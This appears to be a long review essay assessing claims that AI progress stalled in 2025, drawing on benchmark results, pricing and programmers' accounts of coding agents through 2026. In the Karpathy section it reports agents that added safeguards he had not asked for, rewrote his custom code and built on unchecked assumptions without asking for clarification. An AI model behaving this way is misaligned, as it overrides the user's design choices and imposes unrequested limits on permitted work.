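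What the record shows about reasoning in general is less clear. Chollet and colleagues call the recent gains genuine progress but warn of a new kind of contamination, because the models' reasoning still depends on what their training data covers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that companies now tune their systems to the logic of these puzzles. OpenAI did not say whether it had done so. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on Artificial Analysis's broader index of ten tests, compared with 70 for GPT-5.1, so the tripled score on one kind of puzzle was a poor guide to the overall gain.

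### GDPval and its judges

In its announcement, OpenAI put more weight on GDPval, its own test of office work. The company said GPT-5.2 Thinking beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons and was its first model to perform at or above expert level.

To build the test, OpenAI chose 44 well-paid occupations that involve mostly computer work, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Practitioners with an average of 14 years in the job supplied 1,320 tasks based on work they had done, such as a legal brief, a nursing schedule or a sales forecast. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

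The main results use 220 of the tasks. Another expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. When two experts judged the same work, they agreed about 71% of the time.

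In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied about 39%. OpenAI published the test even though a competitor beat it, which makes it less likely that the company rigged the design in its own favour.

GPT-5.2's gain looks smaller once ties are separated out:

| GDPval score | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% |
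| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% |
| Version without ties | 37.1% | 61.0% |

Ties rose from about 3% of comparisons to 21% and account for more than half of the 32-point gain. OpenAI did not explain the increase in ties in its announcement. Ethan Mollick wrote that the model "wins 71% of the time", but only half of the comparisons were clear wins. The gain is measured against GPT-5 from August, so it took four months, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored about 60% during that time. Even so, a rise from 37% to 61% on the version without ties is large.

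GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work difficult. Its instructions contain everything the worker needs to know, and its tasks don't require talking to a colleague, using the company's own software or working out what the client really wants. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Adam Karvonen gave Opus his own manufacturing tasks and thought its work was awful, although it scored near parity with people in that field on GDPval.

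OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.2 did these tasks more than 11 times as fast as the professionals and for less than 1% of the cost. But someone has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a worker who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × time to do it by hand

The average task took 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, but the formula gives a total of about 360 minutes, which saves 11%. With GPT-5.2's 70.9%, and 37 minutes for the model's own work, the total is about 264 minutes, which saves 35%. These estimates are rough. A worker might only need to repair a bad result instead of redoing the task, which would save more time, but the formula also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

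The saving is useful and bears on the third stall claim, that gains showed up on benchmarks but not in use. But it was calculated from a formula, and nobody had measured it in an office.

### Price and independent scores

OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, 40% more than for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 Pro cost 12 times as much as the standard model. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, called the 40% increase rare and noted that OpenAI itself had reported most of the benchmark scores available at launch.

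Artificial Analysis revised its index soon afterwards. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, it dropped three tests that the best models had nearly mastered and added harder ones, including one that penalises wrong answers. The table gives both versions of the index and the cost of running all the tests in the old one.

| | GPT-5.2 (extra high effort) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
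|---|---|---|---|
| New index (v4.0) | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| Old index | 73 | 70 | 73 |
| Cost of running the old index | $1,294 | $1,498 | $1,201 |

The same Gemini 3 Pro model tied for first on the old index and came third on the new one. When three models are this close, the choice of tests can decide their order. The costs are also similar, with GPT-5.2 in the middle. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.2 needed fewer tokens to reach a given quality, which would offset its higher price, but running the old index cost about 50% more with it than with GPT-5.1.

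The revised index includes GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's office test in which Gemini 3 Pro judges the work. GPT-5.2 was rated 1428 and Opus 4.5 1399, so by the Elo formula GPT-5.2 would win about 54% of head-to-head comparisons. That lead is much smaller than the ten points or more on OpenAI's human-judged version. Gemini and the human judges may each have their own biases.

OpenAI said answers containing errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1. It also published the underlying rates, whereas for GPT-5 in August it had mostly given relative reductions. The 30% reduction was with web search on, where the share of answers containing an error fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, GPT-5.2 scored −4, compared with +2 for GPT-5.1 and +13 for Gemini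 3 Pro. The model had got better at using search, but not at identifying gaps in its knowledge.

### Why the response was muted

In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the model was "not the step change that is implied by its headline benchmarks". He recommended it for problems that need a lot of thinking and as a rival to Opus 4.5 for programming, but preferred Opus for most other questions. He was struck by how little reaction there was and blamed fatigue, since this was OpenAI's third major release in just over four months. As a result, people knew less about GPT-5.2 than they had about earlier models at the same stage.

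Slowness was the most common complaint. One user waited seven minutes for the model to extract 1,000 words from a PDF. Another waited nearly an hour for Pro to make slides and then got an error. Shumer called the model incredibly impressive but too slow, and used Opus 4.5 for everyday questions. Many people also disliked its cold, argumentative manner, a month after OpenAI had tried to make GPT-5.1 warmer.

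High reasoning effort explains both the slowness and the records. OpenAI ran most of the benchmarks at the highest reasoning effort, and ran GDPval at "heavy", the highest setting available to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan. Few people used the model that way. People using GPT-5.2 Instant were not using the system that had broken the ARC record, and Chollet and colleagues cite Altman as saying that only about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had ever tried the thinking mode.

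Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to do well on a narrow range of common tasks without making it much more intelligent. He pointed to OpenAI's safety testing, in which GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on tests of AI research work and succeeded in six of nine simulated cyberattacks, against seven for Codex-Max. His suspicion is reasonable, but Codex-Max was a specialist programming model, and METR later measured a longer time horizon for GPT-5.2. Some independent tests support him. GPT-5.2 scored 71.8% on the SWE-bench organisers' own leaderboard, about 2.5 points behind both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although OpenAI reported 80.0% on the same benchmark.

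Early independent results were not always reliable either. Mowshowitz listed a score of 0% for GPT-5.2 on CritPt, a set of unpublished physics problems, but the later index lists 11.6%, the highest of any model.

### Four hours without supervision

People who gave GPT-5.2 long programming jobs were much more enthusiastic. One left it upgrading a large codebase for 12 hours and only had to tell it to continue a couple of times. Another gave the same specification to three companies' agents and went for a three-hour walk. When he got back, Gemini was stuck in a loop and Claude had not followed the specification. OpenAI's Codex had written 4,500 lines of code that he thought was pretty good.

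The best-documented case is in Willison (2025), *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*. JustHTML is a Python library that reads web pages, including badly written ones, by following a long and complicated set of rules. Emil Stenström had spent a couple of months building it with coding agents. Willison asked GPT-5.2, running in Codex, to write a JavaScript version. He had it draft a plan, checked the plan, asked for a small working version, and then told it to do the rest.

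He bought and decorated a Christmas tree and watched a film while it worked. After about four hours and eight prompts, he had 9,000 lines of code that passed about 9,200 tests. The job would have cost $29.41 at OpenAI's developer prices, but his $20 monthly subscription covered it. The only real interruption was a wait of about 40 minutes after he used up his allowance.

This is good evidence against the fourth stall claim, that agents were too unreliable for real work, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The agent had a finished program to copy and thousands of existing tests that showed what was still wrong. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI can reliably automate tasks when the training data covers the subject and the task gives feedback that a computer can check. Willison's project met both conditions, but most office work doesn't meet the second.

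Willison's experience also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was better than its competitors. He saw no reason why Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro could not have done the same, but he had not tested them, which would have taken another four hours and several million tokens.

### DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash

DeepSeek released V3.2, an open model, on 1 December, the day of Altman's memo. DeepSeek's own service charged $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens. GPT-5.2's output tokens cost about 33 times as much.

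Broader tests showed that open models were further behind than the company's claims of gold-level contest results for a variant of V3.2 had suggested. On Artificial Analysis's new index, the best open model, GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 42 points, nine behind GPT-5.2. The gap was especially large in office work, where GLM-4.7's rating of 1185 on GDPval-AA means that GPT-5.2 would win about four out of five comparisons between them. For many customers, a somewhat worse model at a small fraction of the price is still the better purchase.

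Google released Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December at $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's prices. Google reported a score of 78.0% for Flash on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 76.2% for Pro. OpenAI later found flaws in the benchmark that make a difference of under two points meaningless, but customers could now get roughly the same score for much less than a month earlier, a kind of progress that record scores alone don't show.

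### Three companies in 24 days

Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out within 24 days and scored within three points of each other on both versions of Artificial Analysis's index. The top score on the old index was 73 when Gemini 3 Pro came out and still 73 after GPT-5.2, so by that measure OpenAI had caught up with Google but had not passed it.

The three companies had probably not reached the same ceiling, though a sceptic could take this as a sign that they had. Each had just improved a great deal on its own earlier work, and on ARC-AGI-2, where there was still plenty of room for higher scores, each of the three releases scored well above the one before. Companies stuck at a common limit would be unlikely to produce that sequence, even if some of them had practised on similar puzzles.

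GPT-5.2 also weakened the idea that OpenAI had run out of ways to improve its pretraining. The model's knowledge extended to August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, and OpenAI said the improvements included pretraining. It did not say whether it had trained a new model from scratch or continued training an old one, and it did not disclose the model's size or how much computing power it had used. As with Gemini 3, outsiders could not tell whether a larger pretraining run had made the model better.

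## How commentators changed their minds, and who did not

Few commentators changed their minds in the weeks when GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. More did between late December 2025 and the end of February 2026, when a series of well-known programmers wrote that coding agents had started to work. People whose doubts had little to do with programming mostly kept them.

### Andrej Karpathy

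Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, became the standard example of a commentator who changed his mind, but his two remarks were about different things. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents in general "just don't work", and in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically work".

In October, Karpathy was using Claude and Codex every day and called them "extremely impressive", according to the transcript in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. When he said agents didn't work, he meant that they couldn't replace an employee or an intern. Such an agent would have to remember what people told it, operate a computer and be more intelligent than the models available then. He thought this would take about a decade, an intuition based on some 15 years of watching predictions in the field. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents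 only the day before, pointed out at the time that Karpathy was using the word "agent" differently.

Karpathy's low opinion of agents as programmers came largely from one project, nanochat, which is about 8,000 lines of code that build a small version of ChatGPT from start to finish. It took him a little over a month. Nanochat trains on eight chips at once, and he had written his own code to keep them in step. The models kept trying to replace it with the standard routine used in most published code. They also added safeguards he didn't need and called outdated functions, so he judged them "not net useful". They did help with routine code and with translating one component into Rust, a language he was fairly new to. He already had a working Python version of that component and tests to check the translation against.

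Fortune (2025) called the Karpathy interview a "sobering assessment" and quoted his complaint that the industry was overselling what was really "slop". A few sentences later in the transcript, he says, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work."

In late December he posted that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". According to *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, he thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available "over the last ~year", and he blamed his own lack of skill for not having done so.

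A month later, Karpathy dated the change more precisely. In a post of 26 January, which *LLM Coding Notes* (2026) summarises, he said that in November he had done about 80% of his programming by hand or with autocomplete and 20% with agents, and that in December the proportions had reversed. He called it the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) adds that he thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. On 26 February, in a statement Willison (2026) quotes, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December".

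Karpathy's opinion of the older tools fell after he stopped using them. In October he used them daily, and in February he said they had basically not worked. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach, 2026) summarises a later interview in which he settled on "kind of helpful". The change in his habits is probably real, since he gave rough figures for it within weeks, but hindsight seems to have exaggerated the contrast.

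His examples also changed. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) describes a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a plain English description. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. But he had told Patel in October that agents were already good at code that is common on the internet, and a dashboard is fairly ordinary, so this example doesn't show that an agent could now handle nanochat, where he had written almost everything in an unusual way. The switch from 20% to 80% is better evidence because it covers all his programming, though it's still his own estimate.

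In January he still advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" on code that mattered. He said the agents' errors had become subtler, like those of a hasty junior developer. Agents built on wrong assumptions without checking them, rarely asked for clarification, and might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. They mainly helped him take on more projects, rather than finish the same ones faster. All of this is consistent with his October estimate for an agent that could replace an employee, so The Decoder went too far when it wrote that he was "completely reversing course".

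### Willison, Ford and Woolf

Willison's change of mind is easier to follow because he writes almost every day. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, he could not confidently say that it had made a difference to his work. He spent much of December using it in Claude Code, which he "leaned hard into", as he put it in his monthly newsletter. On 4 January he called the new models an inflection point, meaning that small improvements had carried them over "an invisible capability line" and opened up much harder programming problems. By this description, the models needn't have improved any faster than before.

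Willison's *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) looks back from 24 November 2026, a year after the launch of Opus 4.5. He remembers it as the first model with which Claude Code usually got things right at the first attempt. Before that, he says, he had to correct it too often for it to speed him up. In his launch-day article, however, he wrote that going back to the older Sonnet 4.5 had not slowed him down. Both accounts may be true, since he had tested Opus 4.5 for only a weekend, but the anniversary article gives no sign that he missed the turning point while he was using the model.

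He now counts two more inflection points, one in the summer with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and one in the autumn, when models became good at 3D modelling and game design. He was undecided about a fourth. Having that many in a year makes the November 2025 models look less like a unique break.

Paul Ford, a writer and programmer who used to run a software consultancy, reached a much wider audience with an opinion piece in *The New York Times*, which Willison discussed on 18 February. Ford wrote that Claude Code had always been helpful but "in November it suddenly got much better". Such tools had often been "halting and clumsy", he wrote, but now an agent could run for an hour and make a complete, credible website or app, though with flaws. He had been finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or more.

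Ford also estimated that he would have paid $25,000 for someone to rebuild his personal website, and would once have charged $350,000 to clean up and present a large data set for a friend. He did both himself on a plan costing $200 a month. The larger figure is what a client would have paid at the height of the market in 2021 for a product manager, a designer, two engineers and four to six months' work. It's a poor measure of what the result was worth to him, because he would probably not have left his side projects in folders for ten years if he had valued them at anything like those prices.

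Max Woolf, a programmer and self-described sceptic of coding agents, published a long account of trying them, which Willison covered on 27 February. Woolf began with small programs that collect information about YouTube videos and worked up to a Rust version of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. He wrote that Opus 4.5 and its successors were "an order of magnitude better" at programming than models only months older, and complained that nobody could say so in public without sounding like a promoter.

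He offered no measurement to support the factor of ten. A finished, well-tested program already existed for his most ambitious project, as it did for Willison's conversion of JustHTML. Opus 4.6 and a newer OpenAI coding model were also out by the time he wrote, so later models may have done some of the work that people credited to November's models in their February testimonials.

In March Willison wrote about a large set of changes that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, had made to Liquid, a piece of software the company uses. The changes made Liquid 53% faster at its main job. Lütke's record shows 1,658 code contributions in a year, scattered lightly over several months up to November and then rising sharply in December, January and February. This evidence depends less on memory, because a log recorded the dates as the contributions happened. But Lütke is one man with unusual freedom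 to choose his work, and a count of contributions doesn't measure their value.

Some programmers had changed their minds much earlier. *A Year Of Vibes* (Ronacher, 2025) quotes its author's statement from June, five months before Opus 4.5, that he mostly used Claude Code, "almost entirely hands-off". Ronacher, who left the software company Sentry in 2025 to start his own, had evidently found ways of working that suited weaker models. Whether a model was good enough to use this way therefore depended on who was using it and what they were building.

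### The badly timed video

On 29 January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded an explanation of why people in the technology industry had become more pessimistic about AGI during 2025. The expected date for strong AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from July 2031 to November 2033 in a year.

Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gives three main technical reasons:

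- People had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming would make models better at everything else, such as booking a flight, and it mostly hadn't.
- More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which uses more computing for every question. There weren't enough chips in the world to multiply thinking time again by as much.
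- Reinforcement learning was very inefficient. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI costs, estimated that it might use computing a million times less efficiently than pretraining had.

Wiblin said he wasn't confident in this reasoning, because companies had always found something else to scale up when one method ran out. He said many people thought Opus 4.5 was changing the outlook for agents. If so, he said, it would be because Anthropic had trained it on agent tasks, not because its reasoning had generalised.

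By July, Wiblin was calling his earlier video perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026), recorded on 3 July, names Opus 4.5 as the key breakthrough. He could see no progress on the supposed obstacles, such as learning on the job. His best explanation was that more data and computing had lowered the chance of a mistake at each step, until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. This reverses Marcus's argument that errors compound across steps.

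Wiblin also withdrew part of his argument about thinking time. In January he had said that some agents might cost as much per hour as a human engineer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had since analysed METR's tests and found that agents cost about 3% as much as a person would on the tasks they completed, and that this share hadn't risen as the tasks got longer. Wiblin had looked at the growing cost of each job without allowing for the size of the jobs. He acknowledged that this was one analysis of one benchmark, but it changed his view considerably.

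His forecast moved about a year earlier. In January he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027. In July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. The revision was moderate, although he opened his second video by describing a 180-degree turn in mood. He still thought that models did much worse on messy, open-ended work than on programming, and he didn't know whether the gap was closing. Much of his January explanation therefore survived, and he had been wrong mainly about how soon agents would become useful.

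### The people who kept their doubts

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is the most careful statement of the sceptical view from that winter. It came out after Gemini 3, which it mentions. Patel was "moderately bearish in the short term" but very optimistic about the long term, and expected true AGI within a decade or two.

Patel's main argument was based on the AI companies' own spending. They were paying for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to do things like use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI was not close if they weren't. He illustrated this with a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher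 replied that this was a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and nobody wants to build a new training process for every small task in every workplace.

One objection is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepted this for common tools but thought most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. A reader of the essay raised a harder objection, that agents might automate most of the programming in AI research without ever learning as people do. If the research then ran several times faster, the remaining work on the learning problem could take one to three years instead of 5 to 15. Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that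 researchers had failed to solve for decades. He and the reader disagree about how much of research consists of programming and running experiments, and the releases of late 2025 couldn't settle that.

Patel also returned to his June argument that missing abilities, not cautious firms, explain slow adoption. He wrote that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once. A capable AI would be easier to bring in than a new employee, he argued, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. He took AI companies' low revenue as further evidence. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI revenue four orders of magnitude below what it could be. Wiblin's January figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together is an annual rate of $30 billion, so the gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. Patel expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030.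 In July Wiblin thought OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for an annual rate of over $200 billion by the end of 2026.

Patel's revenue timeline therefore looks too slow. His argument about learning on the job has held up better. The programmers' reports are only weak evidence against it, because he explicitly excluded coding when he said that AI was not yet providing much value.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, who had left to start his own company, told Patel in November that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. One reader connected his interview with Patel's essay. People learning calculus make a few predictable mistakes, so a teacher can warn them in advance. A model's mistakes are harder to predict and may differ each time, which makes it difficult to design training that corrects them all.

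Researchers at NeurIPS, the largest annual AI conference, were also doubtful that December, according to TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025). The article reports that "all agreed" that more data, chips and training time no longer brought meaningful returns. It praises Gemini 3 but attributes its success to Google's work on architecture and training methods. It says some attendees wanted the remedies that Marcus had proposed, symbolic logic and "world models". But the article doesn't name or quote any researchers, and thousands of people with differing views attend NeurIPS, so it is weak evidence of what the field thought. It is better evidence that a technology site was still reporting a stall two weeks after Gemini 3 came out.

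Marcus had shortened his long-term forecast before the winter. Wiblin's January video cites a 2025 article by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who wrote that Marcus and Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, once thought human-level AI was decades away and now put it at about ten years. That was a large change for both, but it is little evidence of how they judged the November models. Newport kept his doubts about agents and quoted Karpathy's "Decade of the Agent" in support, although Karpathy had changed his mind about agents as programmers only about two months after giving that interview.

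*AI in 2025* (2025), a long review on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to a mixed verdict. The reviewer wrote that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful" over the year, which is nearly the same point Patel makes in his essay. The reviewer thought models had improved at what companies had trained them for, especially programming, but not hugely at anything else.

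The reviewer tried to work out how much of the apparent progress was real, and suggested four equal parts, with low confidence:

- a general increase in ability
- test questions leaking into the training data
- training aimed at particular benchmarks
- training aimed at a narrow set of useful tasks

On that estimate, only a quarter of the gains would carry over to new kinds of work. Yet three broad measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizons, showed that models had improved as fast in 2025 as in the whole earlier period of language models. The reviewer distrusted these measures less than other benchmarks but still wasn't convinced by them. He had no such reservations about programming, writing that coding "is just different now than it ever was in history", especially for people with little skill.

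### Why it took weeks

The table counts time from the release of Opus 4.5, the model mentioned most by commentators who changed their minds. The dates for Ford and Woolf are when Willison wrote about their articles, and the date for Karpathy's last statement is when Willison quoted it.

| Statement | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| Willison sees no clear difference in his own work | 24 November | 0 |
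| Karpathy has "never felt this much behind" | late December | about 30 |
| Willison calls the models an inflection point | 4 January | 41 |
| Karpathy reports that he has gone from 20% to 80% agents | 26 January | 63 |
| Ford's essay in *The New York Times* | 18 February | 86 |
| Karpathy says agents didn't work before December | 26 February | 94 |
| Woolf reports on his experiments | 27 February | 95 |

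Some of the delay is the time it takes to write and publish. Ford, for example, says he noticed the improvement in November. But writing and publishing time doesn't explain the delay for Willison and Karpathy, who both published opinions throughout.

Part of the explanation is that it takes several long jobs to find out whether an agent can work alone, and people needed time to try. Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design, says in *November Inflection* (2026) that the Christmas break gave people who were too busy with their day jobs a couple of weeks to play with the new models. Willison similarly says that he and many others spent December tinkering and were ready to use the tools for work by January. Fowler also quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand some time in late 2025 without realising that day that they were his last.

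Holidays are an easy test for agents, however, because people work on their own projects, with no deadline and no colleagues who will have to maintain the result. Ford's old side projects and Willison's conversion of JustHTML both fit that description. An agent that does well on such projects may do worse on a company's 15-year-old billing system.

Programmers also read one another's posts. On 30 December, Manrubia (2025) wrote in *Back to the starting line* that Karpathy's post had resonated with him, especially the line about being ten times more powerful. Some people must have tried agents because Karpathy had, or tried harder because he said that failure was a matter of skill. Testimonials can't show how much of the December change came from better models and how much came from people learning to use them.

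The dates in the retrospectives are unreliable too. Willison's verdict of 4 January refers to "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November", but GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and Willison wrote about it that day. Fowler makes the same mistake in his article of 1 May, which quotes Willison's verdict, so he may have taken the date from there. Willison credits GPT-5.1 instead in his label for posts on the subject and in his anniversary article. Karpathy gives the date as December.

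These are small errors by careful people, but they all make the change look tidier than it was. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and the holidays began about two weeks later. Someone who noticed in early January that agents had become much more useful could attribute it to any of these. Calling the episode "November" credits one month's releases and makes a gradual discovery sound sudden.

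### Programmers, and everyone else

Nearly all the commentators who changed their minds wrote software, including Ford, who wrote for a general newspaper but had made his living estimating what software would cost. In LeadDev, a publication for software managers, the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz called the November and December releases the tipping point for generating code. David Crawshaw wrote that he was having more fun programming than ever, but he praised the tools only "in the limited domain of writing computer programs" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

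Wiblin explains well why programmers benefited first. Computers can easily check code, the market for it is large because programmers earn a lot, and AI companies want to automate their own research. Improving coding agents was their top priority that year. The first working agents were also built for programmers, who were used to typing commands. Anthropic's version for other office workers, Claude Cowork, only appeared in January.

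Willison gathered many of the best-known of these opinions under a single label, and introduced Woolf's article as "another in the genre" of posts saying that coding agents had got good in November. A programmer who spent Christmas using Claude Code and was unimpressed had less reason to write about it, and such a post would not have fitted the collection. The testimonials show that many competent people found agents much more useful, but not what share of programmers did.

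The commentators who changed their minds can't show how much AI helps them. *AI in 2025* recalls the METR study in which programmers misjudged the effect of AI tools on their own speed. The tools in that study were already old by December, so the slowdown it found may no longer hold. But the review's lesson that even skilled people are terrible at judging how much AI helps them still applies to all of these commentators.

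Outside programming, people who came to find AI useful give different dates. *AI in 2025* describes starting to use language models for real tasks in May, mainly because AI search had become better than Google's. In January Wiblin said he was using AI for hours a day to learn things and think through health and money questions, though at the end of 2024 he had struggled to find any practical use for it. Neither describes a jump in November. If the models had suddenly become much better at everything, at least some lawyers, teachers or accountants would probably have written articles like Woolf's and picked the same month.

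The press outside technology seems to have changed less. In late January Wiblin described a "whole separate narrative", common among journalists and academics, in which GPT-5 had failed, progress had mostly stopped, and AI was useless and unprofitable. He thought it "completely misguided" and suggested that many who believed it hadn't tried a good model since 2024. Karpathy guessed that month that a double-digit percentage of engineers were going through the same change as he was, while awareness among the public was in the low single digits. Both were insiders describing outsiders without survey data, but they agreed on this despite disagreeing about much else.

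*The New York Times* is the clearest example of a general newspaper that printed both views. In 2025 it published Marcus's essay on the end of the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence, and less than six months later it published Ford's "The A.I. Disruption We've Been Waiting for Has Arrived". Outside contributors wrote both essays, so they don't show that the paper's own reporters had changed their minds. Ford didn't expect to persuade the people close to him, writing that everyone he loved hated the technology and that the people he hated loved it.

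## Which stall claims held up in 2026

By December 2026, a year after GPT-5.2, the companies had released several more generations of models. Commentators in 2025 had treated the seven stall claims as one, but some held up much better than others over the following year.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, whereas a measured ability remains valid because later models add to it. A failure from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about current models, and one from late 2026 is stronger evidence. High scores can also mislead, because a model may have memorized the answers.

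### 1. The best models had nearly stopped improving

The claim that progress had stalled was wrong. The best score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 54.2% in December 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, the best model solved about 5% of the problems when the tier opened in July 2025. OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems between the two results, but that can't account for a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

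METR's longest time horizon was "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure is a minimum. Wiblin cautions against reading too much into it because the people who timed METR's tasks had never seen the code before. A company would normally ask an employee who knew the software well, and that person might need much less time, in some cases perhaps a tenth.

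The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software repairs, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. The figures come from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. OpenAI's audit found that some of the tests reject correct repairs, so a model that passes nearly all of them has probably seen some of the answers.

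Terminal-Bench, the command-line test, is less compromised. According to Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026), the index's figure for it rose from 20% in 2025 to 77.3% a year later.

Unsolved mathematical problems are better evidence than any benchmark, because nobody has published the answers. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, states that certain points of a function all lie on one line. By 2020 mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of the points. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved it for more than 66%. An employee with no mathematical training had asked the model to attempt the hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, it generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. Human mathematicians then condensed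 the argument, a computer checked a formal version step by step, and an independent proof later reached the same bounds by a different method.

In September OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They produced a proof that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The proof is less secure than the Riemann result because independent mathematicians had not finished reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it that month. One mathematician working on the same question says OpenAI started only after hearing of his group's progress, but OpenAI denies that his work influenced the result.

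Customers could not use either system at the time, as with the olympiad models of 2025. But some of the research by Gusev and Bernal Neira's own agents came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months.

### 2. Larger pretraining runs no longer paid

Claude Mythos is probably a clear exception to Newport's claim that scaling up pretraining no longer worked for anyone. Wiblin believes Anthropic trained it from scratch at a larger size than anyone had tried before, and he repeats a rumor that it has perhaps five times as many parameters as the Opus models. It performed better than Anthropic's earlier trend had predicted.

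The claim about size is still a rumour, and nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of pretraining from the company's other changes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives some support for the value of pretraining. According to the report, improvements increasingly come from post-training, but more computing power in the initial training also continues to help.

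The main evidence on the other side is a November 2026 report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 2026 panel of twelve. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that companies are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

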